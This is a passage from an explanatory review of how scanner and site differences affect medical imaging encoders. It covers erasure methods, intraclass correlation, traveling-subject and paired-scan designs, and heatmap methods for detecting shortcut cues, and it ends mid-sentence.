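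ComBat needs a reasonable number of scans from a site to estimate that site's effects. Yang, Shomal-Zadeh and Gholipour (2025), in *Harmonization in Magnetic Resonance Imaging*, survey harmonization methods and warn of overcorrection. If one site mainly scans people with a disease, a method may remove part of the disease's effect along with the site's. They conclude that current methods can make data look alike across sites, but that researchers need better evidence that the biological information survives.

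### Removing the dataset signal did not help

Luu and Tuchinov applied INLP, LEACE, CORAL and adversarial training to all eight representations. None of the 32 combinations significantly improved sequence recognition in unseen datasets, and seven made it significantly worse. The table shows the balanced accuracies for four of the representations.

| Representation | No removal | INLP | LEACE | CORAL | Adversarial |
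|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| BrainFM | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| 3DINO | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| SAM-Med3D | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 |

With ten test datasets, the study could have missed a small benefit, but most of the changes were in the wrong direction. INLP and adversarial training removed only part of the dataset signal, so their failure is less surprising. In most of the networks, LEACE and CORAL removed nearly all of the dataset signal that a linear probe could detect.

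Luu and Tuchinov attribute the failure to the inconsistent directions. If each dataset separates the sequences in its own way, the directions that distinguish the datasets also contain information about the sequences. LEACE reduced sequence recognition accuracy within the training datasets by 0.14 to 0.24 for every network, while deleting 15 random directions reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.05. Aligning averages and spreads can't help either, because it doesn't rotate the directions to match.

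A second cause is probably that seven of the 17 datasets contain only one sequence, so knowing the dataset often reveals the sequence. Erasing the differences between datasets would then remove some information about the sequence, even if every dataset encoded the sequence in the same direction. Luu and Tuchinov did not test LEACE on data with the same mix of sequences in every dataset, so the size of each effect is unknown.

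Sex was a partial exception. For the image statistics, centering raised accuracy in unseen datasets from 0.51 to 0.61, and CORAL, which includes centering, raised it to 0.65. Part of that failure was therefore due to a shift between datasets. CORAL's gains for the networks were not significant, and LEACE did not help any representation.

Sharma and Tapadiva's blood-cell images also show signs of a shift. They deleted the three directions that separate the averages of their four collections and retrained the probes. Macro-F1 rose by an average of 0.063 on other collections and did not fall on the original one. The gain was 0.145 for one version of DINOv2 but at most 0.05 for the DinoBloom encoders, which had been trained on blood cells.

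Correcting a shift can make predictions worse when the new site has a different mix of cases. Most white blood cells in a normal sample are neutrophils, so the average embedding of a new batch lies close to the neutrophils. Subtracting it moves them to the center, which for the probe corresponds to an even mixture of cell types. In Sharma and Tapadiva's tests, standardizing new batches this way reduced macro-F1 by 0.07 to 0.08 when neutrophils dominated. Giving each predicted cell type equal weight in the average avoided this problem and raised macro-F1 by a mean of 0.059.

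In the liver study, a random forest still identified the scanner with an AUC of 0.999 after ComBat, because matching each feature's average and spread leaves other differences that a nonlinear classifier can use. Adversarial training reduced the scanner AUC of the deep network's embeddings from 0.935 to 0.857, but the within-site index on held-out scanners barely changed, from 0.646 to 0.640.

None of these experiments used scans of the same people on different machines, which would allow more targeted corrections.

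### When erasure destroys anatomy

Rahbar also tried to remove the site signal from brain-scan embeddings. INLP reduced the corrected site score at the encoder's last stage from 0.94 to 0.07, and ComBat reduced it to zero. Neither significantly improved predictions of sex or autism at held-out sites. Rahbar attributed this to the embeddings containing little clinical information to begin with. That can't fully explain the result, because Luu and Tuchinov found the same failure with sequences, which the embeddings encode clearly.

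Removal did much more damage to *segmentation*, which means outlining brain structures. Rahbar trained a decoder to draw the outlines from the frozen encoder's features and scored it with the Dice coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect overlap with the reference outlines and 0 for none. On held-out sites, the decoder scored 0.84 before removal. Deleting the site directions at all five stages of the encoder reduced this to 0.18, while deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.83. Deleting the site directions also reduced the score for the putamen, a small structure deep in the brain, from 0.89 to 0.03.

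Rahbar concludes that the directions carrying the site signal also carry anatomy. This is likely, although the experiment may exaggerate the damage from deleting them, for two reasons. Rahbar trained the decoder before deleting the directions, so it had to work with unfamiliar input. Deleting random directions is also a mild control, because they usually account for less of the variation in the features than site directions do. In any case, the decoder had learned from only two sites and already worked well on others, so the site signal was not limiting its performance.

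### What a drop after erasure means

Researchers also delete an attribute from a model's embeddings to test whether the model relies on it. If performance drops, they infer that the model used the attribute. Belrose and colleagues, for example, applied LEACE at every layer of language models to measure how much the models depend on part-of-speech information.

This inference can fail for site. In a variant of the earlier two-number embedding, *u* is 1 for sick patients and 0 for healthy ones, and *v* is still 1 at hospital A and 0 at hospital B. A model whose disease score is *u* does not rely on the hospital. But if 80 percent of hospital A's patients are sick and only 20 percent of hospital B's are, the average of *u* is 0.8 at A and 0.2 at B. LEACE has to make the averages equal, so it can't leave *u* as it is. It preserves only the combination *u* − 0.6*v*, which averages 0.2 at both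 hospitals.

| Patient | Score before erasure | Score after erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Sick, hospital A | 1 | 0.4 |
| Healthy, hospital A | 0 | −0.6 |
| Sick, hospital B | 1 | 1 |
| Healthy, hospital B | 0 | 0 |

The new score depends on the hospital, although the old one did not. The gap between a sick patient at A and a healthy patient at B has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. If the hospitals are the same size, such pairs make up 64 percent of all pairings of a sick patient with a healthy one. With realistic noise, the model would rank more of them wrongly, and a researcher could mistake the drop in performance for evidence that the model had relied on the hospital.

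*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that this conflict is general. When a diagnosis and an attribute are associated, linear erasure over the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the diagnosis or leave the attribute readable among patients with the same diagnosis.

Researchers used LEACE to try to erase whether the patient had a chest drain from the embeddings of 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. A collapsed lung was visible in 88 percent of the images with a drain and 11 percent of those without. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect drains among patients with the same diagnosis. The erasure looked successful when a classifier was given all the embeddings, because it detected drains less well than someone who knew only the diagnosis.

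He and colleagues propose a version of LEACE that equalizes the averages only among patients with the same diagnosis. In the two-hospital example, it would delete *v* and leave *u* unchanged, because equally sick patients have the same *u* at both hospitals. On the X-rays, a linear probe for collapsed lungs regained most of the performance it had lost under ordinary LEACE. This version is therefore a better diagnostic, but it needs patients with every combination of diagnosis and site. It would also delete real differences between the sites' patients, such as more severe disease at one site.

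Testing on an unseen site helps interpret the result of erasure. If a model relied on a site cue that causes errors elsewhere, deleting the cue should improve its performance at new sites, as it did for the blood cells. If performance drops at both old and new sites, as it did for most of the brain-scan representations, erasure has probably removed information useful for the task. If performance does not change, the model may still be using the site signal, because a nonlinear model may be able to detect the site from what a linear method leaves behind.

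## Measuring the same subject twice on different equipment

Researchers who scan the same people on several machines can measure directly how much of a feature's variation comes from the machine. Suppose a feature gives every scan a score, such as the volume of a brain structure or one number from an embedding. The score is the sum of five terms:

score = average + subject + scanner + subject-by-scanner + error.

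The *subject* term is how far a person's score lies above or below the average on every machine. The *scanner* term is the amount a machine adds to everybody's score. The *subject-by-scanner* term covers machines that affect some people more than others, for example by blurring only large heads. The *error* term is whatever changes when the same person goes back into the same machine.

If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the score. The *intraclass correlation* (ICC) is the share of that total that comes from real differences between subjects:

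ICC = *σ*²<sub>subject</sub> / (*σ*²<sub>subject</sub> + *σ*²<sub>scanner</sub> + *σ*²<sub>subject-by-scanner</sub> + *σ*²<sub>error</sub>).

*Beyond Point Estimates* (Liu, Hong and Tong, 2026) describes the most widely used version, which has only two parts, the variance between people and the variance between repeated measurements of one person. It has no scanner term, so scanner differences end up in one of those two parts, depending on the study's design.

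### Retesting people on their own scanner

Suppose a feature has a subject variance of 4, a scanner variance of 5 and an error variance of 1, with no subject-by-scanner term. A study recruits patients at many hospitals and scans each patient twice on their own hospital's machine. The scanner shifts the feature by the same amount both times, so its effect looks like a lasting difference between patients. The variance between patients is 4 + 5 = 9 and the variance between repeats is 1, so the apparent ICC is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

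Another study scans each patient on two different machines. The scanner's contribution now differs between a patient's two scans, so the variance between patients is 4 and the variance between repeats is 5 + 1 = 6, which gives an ICC of 4/10. The table adds two more features for comparison.

| Feature responds to | Subject variance | Scanner variance | Error variance | ICC, own scanner | ICC, different scanners |
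|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and scanner | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Scanner only | 0 | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Subject only | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

When each patient is rescanned on the same scanner as before, a feature that contains nothing about the patients scores higher than one that responds only to them. Tracking the apparatus can therefore raise a feature's ordinary test-retest reliability. If the whole study uses a single machine, the scanner adds the same amount to every patient's value, and the first feature's score of 4/5 does not reveal the problem.

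The choice of statistic also matters, because Pearson's correlation, which older studies often reported, can be 1.0 even when the second set of measurements is a shifted or stretched copy of the first. If every patient moves from scanner A to scanner B, the first feature's correlation would be about 0.8 no matter how much B adds to everyone's score. A researcher who will subtract each scanner's average before comparing people can use that figure, but it would mislead a doctor who compares a patient's old scan on A with a new one on B.

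Subtracting each scanner's average removes only the scanner term. Suppose the 5 units of scanner variance were really 3 units of scanner variance and 2 of subject-by-scanner variance. The ICCs would still be 0.9 and 0.4, but the ICC after subtraction would be 4 / (4 + 2 + 1), or 0.57, instead of 0.8. Researchers need some repeat scans on the same machine, as well as scans on different ones, to separate subject-by-scanner variance from ordinary error.

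Brain scans show how much measurements of one person can differ between machines. *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time* (Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev, 2025) used FastSurfer, a neural network that outlines brain structures, to measure 15 scans of one healthy volunteer. The first five scans came from one machine on consecutive days, and the rest from other machines at other sites.

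| Structure | Same scanner: range (standard deviation), cm³ | Different scanners: range (standard deviation), cm³ |
|---|---|---|
| Left hippocampus | 4.42–4.44 (0.01) | 4.16–4.53 (0.10) |
| Right amygdala | 1.73–1.75 (0.008) | 1.50–1.85 (0.11) |

The standard deviations grew at least tenfold, so the variances grew about a hundredfold. An ICC requires more than one volunteer, and the later scans were also spread over a longer time. But the volunteers in this dataset were aged 24 to 32, and a healthy young adult's hippocampus is unlikely to shrink and regrow by 8 percent. Kondrateva and colleagues question whether anyone can detect real changes of 5 to 10 percent in such small structures.

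The software that measures the scan is also part of the apparatus. Across 73 scans of another man, taken over 17 years, FastSurfer's average volume for his left hippocampus differed from a second program's by about half a cubic centimetre. That is more than the whole range across scanners in the table.

### A feature that ignores its input

A feature that returns 7 for every scan is perfectly stable on any equipment. The ICC gives some protection against mistaking such a feature for a useful one, because the feature has no variance between subjects and any noise would give it an ICC of zero. But many researchers measure stability without accounting for differences between subjects. They often report the cosine similarity between the embeddings of two scans of the same subject, which is 1 if the embeddings point in the same direction. If an encoder places every image close to (10, 0), the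 cosine similarity between any two scans will be nearly 1, even if they come from different subjects.

Researchers can test both properties with PLISM, a pathology dataset. According to Filiot and colleagues, it contains consecutive sections of tissue from 46 organs, stained under 13 conditions and digitized on 7 scanners. Software aligned the 91 resulting versions and cut each into 16,278 tiles, so every tile has a counterpart in every other version. A researcher can measure how similar two counterparts are and check whether a nearest-neighbor search for one finds the other.

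Li and colleagues report both measures for seven encoders, including their own model, HERO. The retrieval columns give the share of tiles whose counterpart was among the ten best matches.

| Encoder | Cosine similarity | Retrieval, new scanner | Retrieval, new stain | Retrieval, both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HERO | 0.933 | 0.793 | 0.424 | 0.280 |
| Virchow2 | 0.777 | 0.609 | 0.306 | 0.163 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.685 | 0.744 | 0.327 | 0.166 |
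| UNI2-h | 0.591 | 0.501 | 0.190 | 0.046 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.570 | 0.592 | 0.118 | 0.054 |
| Phikon-v2 | 0.557 | 0.064 | 0.030 | 0.003 |
| UNI | 0.547 | 0.532 | 0.169 | 0.053 |

Phikon-v2 and UNI have almost the same cosine similarity, but UNI finds the matching image from a new scanner eight times as often. Virchow2's embeddings change less than H-Optimus-0's, yet H-Optimus-0 is better at retrieval. HERO leads on every measure, although its lead over H-Optimus-0 in retrieval on a new scanner is much smaller than its lead in cosine similarity. Like the search test on paired photographs in PairCams, retrieval requires an encoder to be stable and to tell subjects apart.

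Every encoder did worse with a new stain than with a new scanner. Part of that difference may come from the tissue. A laboratory can scan one section many times, but it normally stains a neighboring section for each new condition, and neighboring sections differ slightly.

The same problem affects three-dimensional scans. In *REFORM-3D*, Assefa, Naseer and colleagues (2026) resampled a CT scan from 1 mm between slices to 3 mm and 5 mm, which changes the image without changing the anatomy. They compared their own encoder, Med3DINO, with one called VoCo. VoCo's embeddings moved less after resampling, but VoCo was worse at preserving the pattern of similarities within its feature space, and a classifier trained on its embeddings at one spacing worked less well at another.

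Assefa and colleagues also trained three versions of Med3DINO on the same 62,638 scans, changing only how training handled spacing. The version that ignored physical distance when sampling images had more stable embeddings, but a version that took spacing into account was better at recognizing organs from a few labelled examples. A developer who chose between them on stability alone would have picked the one that was worse at that task.

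### Traveling subjects

In brain imaging, researchers call people who are scanned on several machines *traveling subjects*. Yamashita and colleagues scanned nine such men at 12 sites to separate measurement bias, which comes from the equipment, from sampling bias, which comes from recruitment. *Common Brain Networks Between Major Depressive-Disorder Diagnosis and Symptoms of Depression*, a later study by members of the same group, summarizes the finding that measurement bias in connectivity was larger than the effects of psychiatric disorders, while sampling bias was about as large as those effects. Someone who pooled data from the sites without correcting for these biases could therefore easily mistake either one for a sign of disease.

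*Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* applies the correction to 71,631 connections between 379 brain regions. For each connection, the researchers fitted one regression to data from the traveling subjects and the ordinary participants together, then subtracted only the estimated measurement bias.

As a simplified example, suppose a connection has an average strength of 0.50 among site A's participants and 0.40 among site B's. The traveling subjects, who are measured at both sites, average 0.46 at A and 0.40 at B. Because they are the same people, this 0.06 difference comes from the equipment. The remaining 0.04 of the gap between the sites comes from whom each site recruited. Subtracting 0.06 from A's measurements corrects for the scanner and preserves the difference between the participants. Matching the two sites' averages would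 remove that difference too.

The depression study used this correction only on the data used to develop its model. It used ComBat on the independent validation data, presumably because no travelers had visited those sites. Without travelers, ComBat cannot separate an unrecorded difference between participants from the scanner's effect.

*A multi-site, multi-modal travelling-heads resource for brain MRI harmonisation* (Warrington, Torchi and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger collection called ON-Harmony. Yang and colleagues describe it as 20 healthy volunteers scanned on six machines, and note that functional measurements vary more between scanners than structural ones do. The project also repeated some people's scans on the same machine, which shows how much variation to expect without any change of equipment.

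Even 20 people give an imprecise ICC. In their paper on the ICC, Liu and colleagues calculate a confidence interval by transforming an estimate *r* from *N* people with *k* scans each into

*z* = ½ ln[(1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) / (1 − *r*)].

When *k* is more than 2, the variance of *z* is about *k* / [2(*k* − 1)(*N* − 2)]. For an ICC of 0.4, the 95 percent interval would be 0.14 to 0.68 with nine people on 12 scanners, and 0.19 to 0.61 with 20 people on six. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because the formula treats every scan's deviation as independent, but all the people share the same few scanners.

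Researchers often ignore this uncertainty. Liu and colleagues rechecked the conclusions of eleven articles that relied on ICCs, published in the journal *NeuroImage* from 2022 to 2024. The data clearly supported the conclusions of only two.

### Explanations that change between scans

Researchers can apply the same tests to an *attribution*, an estimate of how much each part of the input contributed to a model's prediction. Doctors might want to use attributions as personal biomarkers, for example to learn which brain networks led a model to predict poor memory for a particular patient. That makes sense only if a second scan of the patient produces similar attributions.

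Bhat, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is Individualized Functional-Network Attribution in Resting-State fMRI Cognitive Prediction*, tested this on data from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative, a long-running study of aging with many sites. They trained a neural network to predict people's scores on two cognitive tests, MMSE and ADAS-Cog13, from the connectivity between 200 brain regions. For each of seven large brain networks, they then deleted every connection involving that network and recorded how much the predicted score changed. This gave them a ranking of the seven networks for each person.

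The researchers compared the rankings computed from the odd and even time points of a single scan. They also compared the ranking from a person's first scan with rankings from the same person's later scans and from other people's later scans. The table gives the average rank correlations.

| Rankings compared | MMSE | ADAS-Cog13 |
|---|---|---|
| Two halves of one scan | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| Two visits by the same person | 0.609 | 0.616 |
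| Visits by two different people | 0.463 | 0.472 |

The two halves of a scan share the machine, the day and the position of the head, so agreement between them is an even weaker test than rescanning someone on the same machine. Reporting only the 0.95 would greatly overstate how reproducible the rankings are.

The last row compares strangers because all three rows would be 1 if the model ranked the networks in the same order for everyone. Two strangers' rankings correlate at about 0.47, so only about 0.15 of the agreement between visits is specific to the person. Part of the shared pattern comes from the method. Deleting either of two networks also removes the connection between them, so their measured importance is linked.

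These figures don't show how much of the drop from 0.95 to 0.61 comes from the scanner. The visits were a median of 24.4 months apart, long enough for an older person's brain to change, and the sites used very different scan settings. The model was also weak, explaining about 5 percent of the variation in one test and 9 percent in the other, and a better model might give more stable rankings. Bhat and colleagues recommend reporting the comparisons between visits and between strangers together, which is sensible for any attribution method.

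### Predictions that change with the scanner

Crossed designs are easier in pathology than in brain imaging, because a technician can put one glass slide through many scanners and the tissue hardly changes. Carloni, Brattoli and colleagues (2025), in *Pathology Foundation Models are Scanner Sensitive*, collected 323 lung cancer specimens and scanned each one on six machines. They rescanned each specimen on one of the machines at half the magnification, for a total of 2,261 images.

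One study used five frozen encoders to predict whether a tumor had a mutation in the EGFR gene. For each specimen, it divided the standard deviation of the scores across scanners by the absolute value of their average, and then averaged this ratio over all specimens. This *coefficient of variation* would be zero if the scanner made no difference. It ranged from 0.324 to 0.450 for the five encoders, so the same tissue could get noticeably different scores on different scanners.

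The ratio of the standard deviation to the average can be large simply because a model's raw scores are close to zero. If two scanners give a specimen scores of 0.1 and 0.3, the standard deviation is 0.1, the average is 0.2 and the ratio is 0.5. Adding 2 to every score would reduce the ratio to about 0.05, although the model would be just as sensitive to the scanner. The ratios are therefore better for showing that the scanner matters than for ranking encoders.

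A two-dimensional map of the embeddings was even less reliable. For four of the encoders, the map grouped images by scanner instead of by specimen. UNI's map showed no grouping by scanner, but UNI's predictions varied across scanners about as much as the other encoders' did, with a coefficient of 0.401.

### Training on paired scans

To reduce the variation, Carloni and colleagues trained a small network that transforms the frozen embeddings before the classifier receives them. They call its training objective ScanGen. For each pair of specimens and each pair of scanners, it minimizes

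(1 − *α*) *d*<sub>same</sub>² + *α* max(0, *r* − *d*<sub>diff</sub>)².

Here *d*<sub>same</sub> is the distance between embeddings of one specimen from two scanners, and *d*<sub>diff</sub> is the distance between embeddings of two specimens from one scanner. The first term pulls embeddings of the same tissue together. The second pushes embeddings of different tissues at least *r* apart, which prevents the network from giving every image the same embedding. *α* balances the two terms.

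They trained this part on 54 specimens and tested the predictions on 224 others.

| Encoder | Variation across scanners, before | After | AUC for EGFR, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phikon | 0.389 | 0.121 | 0.738 | 0.768 |
| UNI | 0.401 | 0.318 | 0.733 | 0.744 |
| Virchow | 0.443 | 0.206 | 0.744 | 0.758 |
| Prov-GigaPath | 0.450 | 0.414 | 0.736 | 0.770 |
| H-Optimus-0 | 0.324 | 0.215 | 0.821 | 0.835 |

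The rise in AUC, though small, is important because a network that made its predictions agree by ignoring the tissue would have a lower AUC. The reduction in variation ranged from 8 percent for Prov-GigaPath to 69 percent for Phikon. For Prov-GigaPath, the variation between the two magnifications increased slightly.

Carloni and colleagues then varied which scanners they trained on, while still testing on all six. With three scanners, the variation fell by an average of 27 percent. Adding more scanners reduced it further, up to about five. The worst combinations often included two models made by Leica. A laboratory that can afford only a few scanners would therefore probably do better with machines that differ from each other.

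Filiot and colleagues fine-tuned ten pathology encoders to respond less to differences in scanner and stain, and the average PathoROB index rose from 0.72 to 0.87. They tested one of these models, H-Optimus-0, for retrieval on SCORPION, a dataset of 480 tissue regions scanned on five machines. They cut each region into 16 tiles and searched for the same tile in the other scanners' images. Neighboring tiles look almost identical, so an encoder that is stable across scanners but can't distinguish fine detail would confuse them. The retrieval score, which is 1 if the right tiles always come first, rose from 0.91 to 0.99 after fine-tuning.

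The fine-tuned models kept their ability to recognize biology. All ten improved on average over 63 clinical tasks, with the mean score rising from 54.9 to 56.6, and nine became better at predicting gene activity from tissue images. The change was most visible in Phikon-v2. Before fine-tuning, a clustering algorithm split its embeddings of lymph node tissue partly by medical center and not at all by the presence of cancer. Afterwards, the clusters matched the presence of cancer well and had almost no relation to the medical center. Fine-tuning worked less well for the older model Phikon, whose index on the same tissue rose only from 0.011 to 0.244.

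In the brain-scan experiments, by contrast, erasing the site signal damaged the anatomical information. A likely reason for the difference is that erasure deletes directions that carry both signals, while fine-tuning lets the network move the biological information to other directions. The two sets of experiments used different kinds of images and tasks, though, so the comparison is only suggestive.

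### Correcting embeddings after the fact

Many laboratories cannot retrain an encoder, but they may be able to correct its output. When Filiot and colleagues mapped H-Optimus-0's embeddings of the same tissue from seven scanners, each scanner's points formed a cloud of about the same shape but in a different place. If changing scanners only shifts the embeddings, a laboratory can scan some slides on two machines, average the shift from the first machine's embeddings to the second's, and subtract that average from the second's. Differences between patients cannot bias this estimate, because each pair of scans comes from the same piece of tissue.

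The simplest correction is to add a fixed shift to each embedding. Multiplying the embedding by a matrix as well can also undo stretching and rotation, but this takes far more data. For an embedding of 1,536 numbers, a researcher must estimate 1,536 values for the shift and about 2.4 million for the matrix. With only a few dozen slides, the researcher has to restrict the matrix heavily to avoid fitting noise.

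Filiot and colleagues doubt that correcting the final embeddings is enough. Their fine-tuned model became good at matching tissue across scanners about eight blocks earlier in the network than the original did. This shows where fine-tuning changed the network, but a simpler correction could still work. ScanGen works only on the final embeddings, and it substantially reduced variation between scanners for most encoders.

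*One-Slide Calibration of Pathology Foundation Models* (2026) sets out a careful way to compare such corrections. It uses SCORPION, whose 480 regions come from only 48 slides, and measures three things for each method:

- the distance between a corrected embedding and the embedding of the same region from the reference scanner
- how far the method moves embeddings that came from the reference scanner and needed no correction
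- how often the nearest of 80 regions from the reference scanner is the right one.

The retrieval measure would detect a method that reduces distances by making all regions alike. The study also resamples whole slides to calculate its confidence intervals. Ten regions of one slide share the same patient and preparation, so counting them as independent would make the results look more precise than they are.

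The University of Chicago's *Embedding-Space Harmonization for Robust Foundation Model Deployment* advertises FEATMAP, a method that may become a commercial product. FEATMAP learns a reusable transformation from paired data in which only the unwanted condition changes. The university reports that it makes embeddings more similar and improves predictions across pathology scanners and MRI field strengths, but gives no figures, so readers can't judge how well it works or how many pairs it needs.

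### Simulating the scanner

Adding computer-generated artifacts to a scan is a cheaper substitute for rescanning the subject. In *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?*, Mielcarz, Klaaby and Ghazi (2026) added seven kinds of artifact to clean brain scans, each at five settings, and compared the embeddings from five frozen encoders before and after.

Some of the simulations follow the physics of the scanner. An MRI machine records a signal with two components and usually displays only its overall size. To imitate noise, the researchers therefore replaced each brightness value *I* with

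√[(*I* + *σε*₁)² + (*σε*₂)²],

where *ε*₁ and *ε*₂ are random numbers and *σ* sets the amount of noise. The result can't be negative, so black background turns grey, as it does in real scans. For ghosting, which produces faint displaced copies of the head, they weakened every third line of the image's frequency data. Other changes were only approximate, such as a contrast curve that does not correspond to any particular scanner setting.

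*Centered kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the embeddings from before and after an artifact is introduced. It is high if scans that were close together before are still close together afterwards. Under many artifacts, CKA fell sharply even though the embeddings still varied in about as many directions as before. The artifacts had changed which scans the encoder placed close together, without making it treat all scans alike.

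3DINO was the most consistently stable encoder, and BrainIAC was very sensitive to several artifacts. This agrees with Luu and Tuchinov's tests on real datasets, where 3DINO did best on unseen data and BrainIAC did no better than an untrained network. NeuroVFM ranked between the two even though it was trained on about 5.2 million three-dimensional MRI and CT images, so a large training set did not guarantee stability.

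With simulation, a researcher can change one thing at a time for every patient in the dataset, including sick people, without scanning anyone again. But a simulated artifact may differ from what a real scanner produces. Mielcarz and colleagues chose the settings by looking at the images rather than measuring real machines. They also applied each artifact separately, while two real scanners usually differ in several ways at once. The artifacts that most changed the embeddings only partly overlapped with those that most disturbed a separate network for outlining tumors, so a test on embeddings alone is a poor guide to which artifacts will harm a particular application.

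### What crossed designs miss

Traveling-subject studies are expensive because they need scanner time at every site and volunteers willing to visit them all. Yang and colleagues name cost and small samples as the main weaknesses of such studies. Each X-ray or CT scan also exposes the person to radiation, which makes repeated scans of healthy people hard to justify.

Most travelers are healthy, which limits how well their results apply to patients. The ICC depends on how much the people in the study differ. In the earlier example, the subject variance was 4 and the ICC was 0.4. On the same scanners, a group that included both healthy and very sick people might have a subject variance of 14, which would raise the ICC to 14/20, or 0.7. A more uniform group with a subject variance of 1 would have an ICC of 1/7, or 0.14. Researchers should therefore report the separate variances as well as the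 ICC.

The scanner may also affect diseased tissue differently than healthy tissue. If one machine shows healthy tissue correctly but makes tumors look fainter, the bias won't appear in scans of healthy volunteers, and a correction based on those scans would leave the error in patients' scans. Pathology datasets avoid this problem because the slides come from patients. However, rescanning a finished slide misses differences introduced before the scan, including how the laboratory cut and stained the tissue.

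The estimates apply only to the equipment in the study. A hospital that buys a different scanner, or updates the software on the old one, needs new paired scans before it can use the same correction. Researchers can hold out one scanner to check how well a correction works on a machine it was not fitted to, but with five or six machines they cannot learn much about the range of equipment in use.

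A feature can also have a high ICC across scanners without measuring the disease. Age and body size are real differences between people that every scanner can record, so a feature that responds to a small ribcage would have an excellent ICC. That feature would still be a shortcut in a dataset like COVIDx, where nearly all the children belong to one class.

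## Heatmaps and edited images as shortcut detectors

Repeated scans can show that a model's output changes with the equipment, but not what in the image the model responds to. To find out, researchers often make a *heatmap*, which colours each part of an image by its attribution. If a pneumonia detector's heatmap highlights the metal token in the corner instead of the lungs, the detector has probably learned a shortcut.

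### How heatmaps work

One method, *layer-wise relevance propagation*, divides the model's score among the pixels. It works backwards from the output, one layer at a time. Each unit *j* has a share of the score, *R*<sub>*j*</sub>, and passes it back to the units that fed into it, in proportion to what each contributed. Unit *i* therefore receives

*R*<sub>*i*</sub> = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> (*z*<sub>*ij*</sub> / Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *z*<sub>*kj*</sub>) *R*<sub>*j*</sub>,

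where *z*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the contribution of unit *i* to unit *j*. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. At the end every pixel has a number, and the numbers add up to the score. Other methods use gradients, which measure how much the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Heatmaps are good at revealing cues that occupy a small area. If a token of 100 pixels adds 4 points to a score, each of its pixels gets 0.04 points and the token stands out. If the image's overall contrast adds the same 4 points, each pixel of a 224 by 224 image gets about 0.00008 points and no region stands out. A heatmap can also mislead when it highlights the right place. If a model responds to scanner noise within the lungs, the heatmap will highlight the lungs, and a viewer could easily conclude that the model has found disease.

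### The watermark on the horse pictures

In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) compared a neural network with an older type of classifier. Both recognized horses accurately in a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. The neural network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, but the older classifier's heatmap highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag made the older classifier much less confident that the picture showed a horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the classifier's answer from "car" to "horse".

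The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. Many researchers call reliance on such cues the *Clever Hans effect*.

Nobody can inspect thousands of heatmaps closely, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy. It computes a heatmap for every image in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size, and groups similar ones. A person then looks only at groups that are clearly separate from the rest. For the horse images, SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps, which highlighted the horse and rider, the tag in upright pictures, the tag in wide pictures, and hurdles or other signs of riding.

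SpRAy also exposed a flaw in the neural network that the team had missed when checking heatmaps by hand. The network recognized aeroplanes partly by the padding the software had added to make pictures square. Changing the padding strongly affected its output.

SpRAy works best when a cue appears in the same place in many images. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used it to find which training images contained a shortcut when very few images broke the link between the shortcut and the label. They report that it worked poorly when so few images did so, and when the features were complex.

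### Heatmaps for models trained without labels

A heatmap can explain why a frozen encoder, which makes no diagnosis, gives two images similar embeddings. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) used a version of relevance propagation that divides the similarity between two images among pairs of regions, one from each image. They applied it to PubMedCLIP, a medical vision-language encoder, and found that the encoder treated pairs of COVID-19 X-rays as similar because both images had text written on them.

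A classifier trained on these embeddings had a balanced accuracy of 88.6 percent. It correctly classified every COVID-negative image from NIH but misclassified 40 percent of the negative images from the collection that supplied the COVID-19 cases. The test set had only 25 of the latter, so the 40 percent rate is imprecise.

The general-purpose encoder CLIP relied on a logo to match pictures of garbage trucks. Adding the logo to every picture in a truck classification test reduced accuracy from 85.0 to 80.5 percent. Accuracy with the logo rose back to 85.0 percent after researchers removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text.

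Kauffmann and colleagues also found a way to detect a cue that is spread over the whole image. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, from coarse to fine, and relevance propagation can divide a score among these patterns instead of among pixels. They tried this on a system that detects manufacturing defects by comparing photographs with pictures of defect-free products. Ordinary heatmaps mostly highlighted the defects, but also faintly highlighted some of the background. Dividing the score among wave patterns showed that the background's contribution came from very fine detail.

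That detail depended on how software had resized the photographs. When the team switched to a smoother resizing method, the share of defects the system missed rose from 4 to 26 percent, even though the pictures were better. Blurring the input prevented most of that increase. A heatmap can therefore reveal a cue spread across an image if someone divides up the image in a way that concentrates the cue.

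### When nobody knows what to look for

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested explanations on models whose shortcuts they had created. The models estimated bone age from hand X-rays, graded arthritis from knee X-rays or named dog breeds. In some training sets, the researchers gave one class an artifact: a hospital tag, a pair of stripes or a blurred background.

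To confirm that a model relied on the artifact, they added it to images that the model had assigned to other classes. A model counted as *spurious* if more than 85 percent of these images switched to the artifact's class, and as *normal* if fewer than 10 percent did for any artifact. They then tested three families of explanation:

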